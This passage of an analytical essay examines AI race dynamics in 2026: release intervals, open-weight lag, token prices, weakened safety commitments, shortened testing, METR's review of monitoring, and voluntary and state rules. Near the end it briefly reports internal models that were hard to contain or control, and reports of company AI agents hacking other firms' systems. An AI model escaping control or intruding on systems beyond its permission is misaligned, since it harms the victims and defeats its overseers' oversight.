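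Technical progress is slower than these intervals suggest. In Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026), Neon scores only one point more than Gemini 4 Carbon, another of the four, and costs about 17 per cent less per task. Many releases are cheaper or more specialised versions of an existing model. Anthropic's average interval between releases fell from 46 days in the first half of 2026 to 26 in the second, while OpenAI's rose from 46 to 51, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *لماذا تتوالى إصدارات نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي؟* (2026), an Arabic version of an article by the journalist Mark Sullivan. But the time between entirely new flagships hardly changed at either company. Anthropic's last three Opus models came out on 28 May, 24 July and 22 September, 57 and then 60 days apart.

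Still, each launch gives a company a chance to shorten its testing. In the earlier example, with a revision every four months, careless practice took 26 months to spread from one laboratory to five of the six. With a revision every 26 days, it would take five and a half months.

### How quickly rivals react

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra two days later, according to Mint's *Was this really a watershed week in the history of AI?* On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released two models the same night, as reported in CzechCrunch's *Válka o AI se už měří na minuty*. Nobody can train a model in two days, so at most the companies were timing the release of models they had already finished.

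Some of this could be coincidence. Anthropic released eight flagships and OpenAI six in the 265 days to 22 September. If both had picked their dates at random, we would expect about one pair within two days of each other. Two such pairs in one month are weak evidence of deliberate timing. An analyst at the research firm Gartner, quoted by Asharq Al-Awsat, thinks laboratories time their releases to keep market share, win business customers and influence investors.

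Releases might have become faster even without competition. 新智元 attributes the speedup to AI that helps build its successors. Anthropic reports that Claude could lead less than 1 per cent of the company's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26 per cent in August.

### How long a lead lasts

The pressure on a careful company depends on how soon others can match what it has. Raschka measured this for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). For each one, Raschka counted the days from when a publicly available closed model first scored as high to when the open-weight model's weights became public. The lag was 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which came out on 4 November 2026. By 3 December no open-weight model had beaten Kimi K3.1 Pro, so the lag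 had grown to 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

Other estimates are mostly a little longer. Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks that models can complete. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. The estimate depends a good deal on the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones.

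Mozilla also estimates that the length of tasks open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both rates continued, the gap would close in about 11 months. But Mozilla says the gap reopens with every release cycle, and most customers couldn't run the best open model themselves. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that the best open model that fits on a single server scored 10 points below the top closed model.

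If a leading company is four months ahead of open-weight models, delaying a release by one month for more testing would use up a quarter of that lead. A six-month delay would put its new model two months behind open-weight models that customers can download. Its lead over other closed developers may be even shorter. The true leads could be longer than these figures, because Raschka can compare only public models, and laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

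### Prices and customers

In a world where AI workers can be copied, the price of a token is roughly their wage. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, the average price of a paid token fell by 83 per cent between January and November 2026, according to UA.News' *Amazon unveils open-weight AI model, Nvidia to expand model lineup* (2026). The price therefore halved about every four months. At that pace, it would fall a hundredfold in 27 months.

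Some of the fall reflects customers moving to cheaper models, and some reflects lower running costs, so it doesn't show that profit margins are disappearing. The move has been large at Vercel, a company that runs a similar service, where open-weight models handled 10 per cent of tokens in December 2025, 13 per cent in April 2026 and 56 per cent in September, according to TechRadar's *AI models are becoming outdated at record speed* (2026). By the selection formula, their growth advantage was about 7 per cent a month up to April and 43 per cent a month after it. A type would take ten years to grow from 1 per cent of the market to 99 per cent at the first rate, and less than two at the second. Yet open-weight models accounted for only 14 per cent of spending in September.

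Competition probably caused at least some of the cuts in list prices. On 22 September, OpenAI released two models at half the price of the versions they replaced, and CzechCrunch attributes the cut to pressure from cheaper Chinese rivals.

Customers also abandon individual models quickly. *Teams are moving to new models* (Cawley, 2026) reports from Vercel's data that use of a model peaks within four weeks of release and then halves about every six weeks. At that rate, use falls to about 5 per cent of its peak within six months of peaking. Vercel's customers are developers who chose a service that makes switching easy, so other users may switch more slowly. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) found that new models on OpenRouter gained users rapidly and levelled off within weeks. Some took users from rivals while others mostly attracted new demand, and many applications used several models at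 once.

Hendrycks's claim that selection already acts on AI is plausible for models that lose half their users in six weeks. But a customer who leaves a model may stay with its developer. Anthropic's Fable 5, for example, lost usage partly to Anthropic's own Opus 5. A race to the bottom by selection would require careless companies to grow faster than careful ones, and none of these figures is evidence that they do.

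### Safety policies, loosened and tightened

Companies have copied careful practices from one another. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which tied the safeguards on its models to how dangerous the models were. OpenAI published a similar policy, the Preparedness Framework, in December 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024, eight months after Anthropic.

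The exceptions spread about as fast. In October 2024 Anthropic added a note that it might lower its required safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had actually changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI may have copied Anthropic, or both may have reasoned the same way about the same problem. Such a clause allows a company to respond to a rival but doesn't itself lower any safeguard. If several companies have one, a single careless release could lead all of them to loosen their safeguards within weeks.

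Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it dropped the central promise of its 2023 policy to stop training more powerful models if it couldn't guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were "blazing ahead". Anthropic also cited the difficulty of measuring the risks and the lack of government action. Under the new version, the company promises to publish regular risk reports, to at least match its rivals' safety efforts, and to delay development if it leads the race and sees a significant risk of catastrophe.

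This is the clearest case of a developer citing competition as its reason for loosening a commitment, although a company may also find it convenient to blame its rivals. Anthropic dropped the promise after 29 months, while it was growing quickly, so it was responding to what it expected rivals to do rather than to lost business.

Testing time may have fallen faster. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given some testers less than a week to check its o3 model, compared with six months for GPT-4 before its release in 2023. That would mean testing time halved about every five months, but these cases probably weren't typical, since the report concerned only some of the testers. People familiar with the testing blamed competitive pressure. OpenAI said it had made testing more efficient, partly by automating it, and a shorter test can be as thorough if more of it is automated.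 However, one person who had tested GPT-4 said that some dangerous capabilities were found only two months into the testing.

Published scores moved the other way over roughly the same period. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stronger controls on AI, grades developers in its *AI Safety Index*.

| Company | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ |
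| OpenAI | D+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C− | C |
| xAI | D− | D | D |
| Meta | F | D | D |

The institute changed its criteria between editions and relies heavily on what companies publish, so part of the rise may reflect better disclosure. All three editions also came before Anthropic dropped its promise. Even so, a simple race to the bottom should have lowered these grades.

The companies with the best safety grades also make the strongest models, the opposite of what we would expect if competition favored carelessness. But this may only mean that successful companies can afford more safety work. Chinese laboratories, several of which got grades of D or lower, generated about three quarters of OpenRouter's tokens in late 2026, according to the tracker cited by UA.News. Customers like their low prices, but nobody has shown how much of the saving comes from doing less safety work.

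### Weak assurance and models held back

A developer can get better grades and still have inadequate safeguards. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published a review of part of Anthropic's risk report on 20 October 2026. Anthropic had claimed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July. METR's best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models still had limited capabilities. METR gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

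METR did not find that competition had caused these weaknesses. They matter to the speed argument because competition quickly removes the protection METR relied on most, the models' limited ability. By the time METR published its review in July, Anthropic had already released Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5.

*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, published by Axios on 24 November 2026, gives some evidence of restraint. According to the article, many staff at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies' strongest internal models can be safely released. These models are far more powerful than the public ones and have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Staff are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back, and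 that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

So competition has not yet forced either company to release everything it has. An unreleased model can still speed up a company's research, and rivals can't see how far ahead it is. Judging by Fudenberg and Koh's model, a few months of such secrecy could be enough to start a race when the danger is moderate. The companies' restraint will be easier to judge once open-weight models match the ones they now sell, which would happen by mid-2027 if recent lags hold.

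Earlier signs of restraint were brief. On 19 August 2026, Siegler (2026) described an apparent pause at the frontier in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, but noted that there was no formal agreement. Fable 5.1 came out 13 days later. On 6 September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for "extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns", and 16 days later OpenAI released two more models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 the same day. According to Mint's *OpenAI & Anthropic Launch Cheaper AI Models Days After Urging Caution*, both companies presented these launches as cheaper tools for everyday business rather than frontier research. That distinction is fair, since cutting prices doesn't advance the most dangerous capabilities, though it does bring in money for the next model.

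The companies also made smaller changes that somewhat limited their freedom. The blogger thezvi reports in *AI #197* that by December, OpenAI had agreed to let some outside evaluators work inside the company, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had described steps his company was taking on its own towards the rules he wanted from Congress.

### What pushes the floor up

On 29 September 2026 the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, along with OpenAI's president, signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agrees to monitor its models for dangerous abilities, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor, and put a committee of independent board members in charge of these measures. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that the accord is not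 legally enforceable, although President Trump called it "morally binding".

The Accord includes no penalties or limit on speed, so Gan predicts that it won't slow the race. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the Accord names no common auditor or testing method, so companies can choose lenient ones. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The leaders of Microsoft and AMD and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but didn't sign. Amazon released Ergo nine weeks after the meeting.

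The Accord followed reports that AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had hacked into other companies' systems. Visible accidents therefore seem more likely to have prompted it than any calculation about where a race would end. If so, voluntary rules may come quickly after a public failure but take longer for dangers that stay hidden.

Binding rules took longer. California's governor vetoed a first attempt, SB 1047, in September 2024. Its successor, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026 and requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require frontier-model developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to *New York RAISE Act*, a November 2026 article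 from The Paypers.

The table compares how long these laws took with the speed of the market. The last column assumes that OpenAI and Anthropic together keep releasing a major model every 18 days.

| Process | Time | Major releases meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Use of a model on Vercel halves | 6 weeks | 2 |
| Open-weight models match a leading closed one (Raschka) | 2 to 6 months | 4 to 10 |
| SB 53, from first bill to force | 12 months | 20 |
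| RAISE Act, from first bill to force | 22 months | 37 |

A slow law can still work, because once in force it covers every later model. But these two laws mostly require openness. SB 53 lets a company weaken its own framework as long as it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. In New York, the fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, less than 0.2 per cent of the yearly revenue of any company the law covers. Neither law would have stopped Anthropic from dropping its promise, but both make it easier for rivals and regulators to see when a company has cut safety work.

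Competition also affects whether governments write stronger rules. When Kimi K3 came out, the White House adviser David Sacks argued that the United States could not risk slowing AI development with excessive regulation, according to NDTV. Big Technology's *Everything You Need to Know About Kimi K3* reports that Ethan Mollick, a professor at Wharton, thought open-weight models could make the government question whether to review American models before release. A one-month review would use up about a third of the lead Raschka measured in December, and a three-month review nearly all of it.
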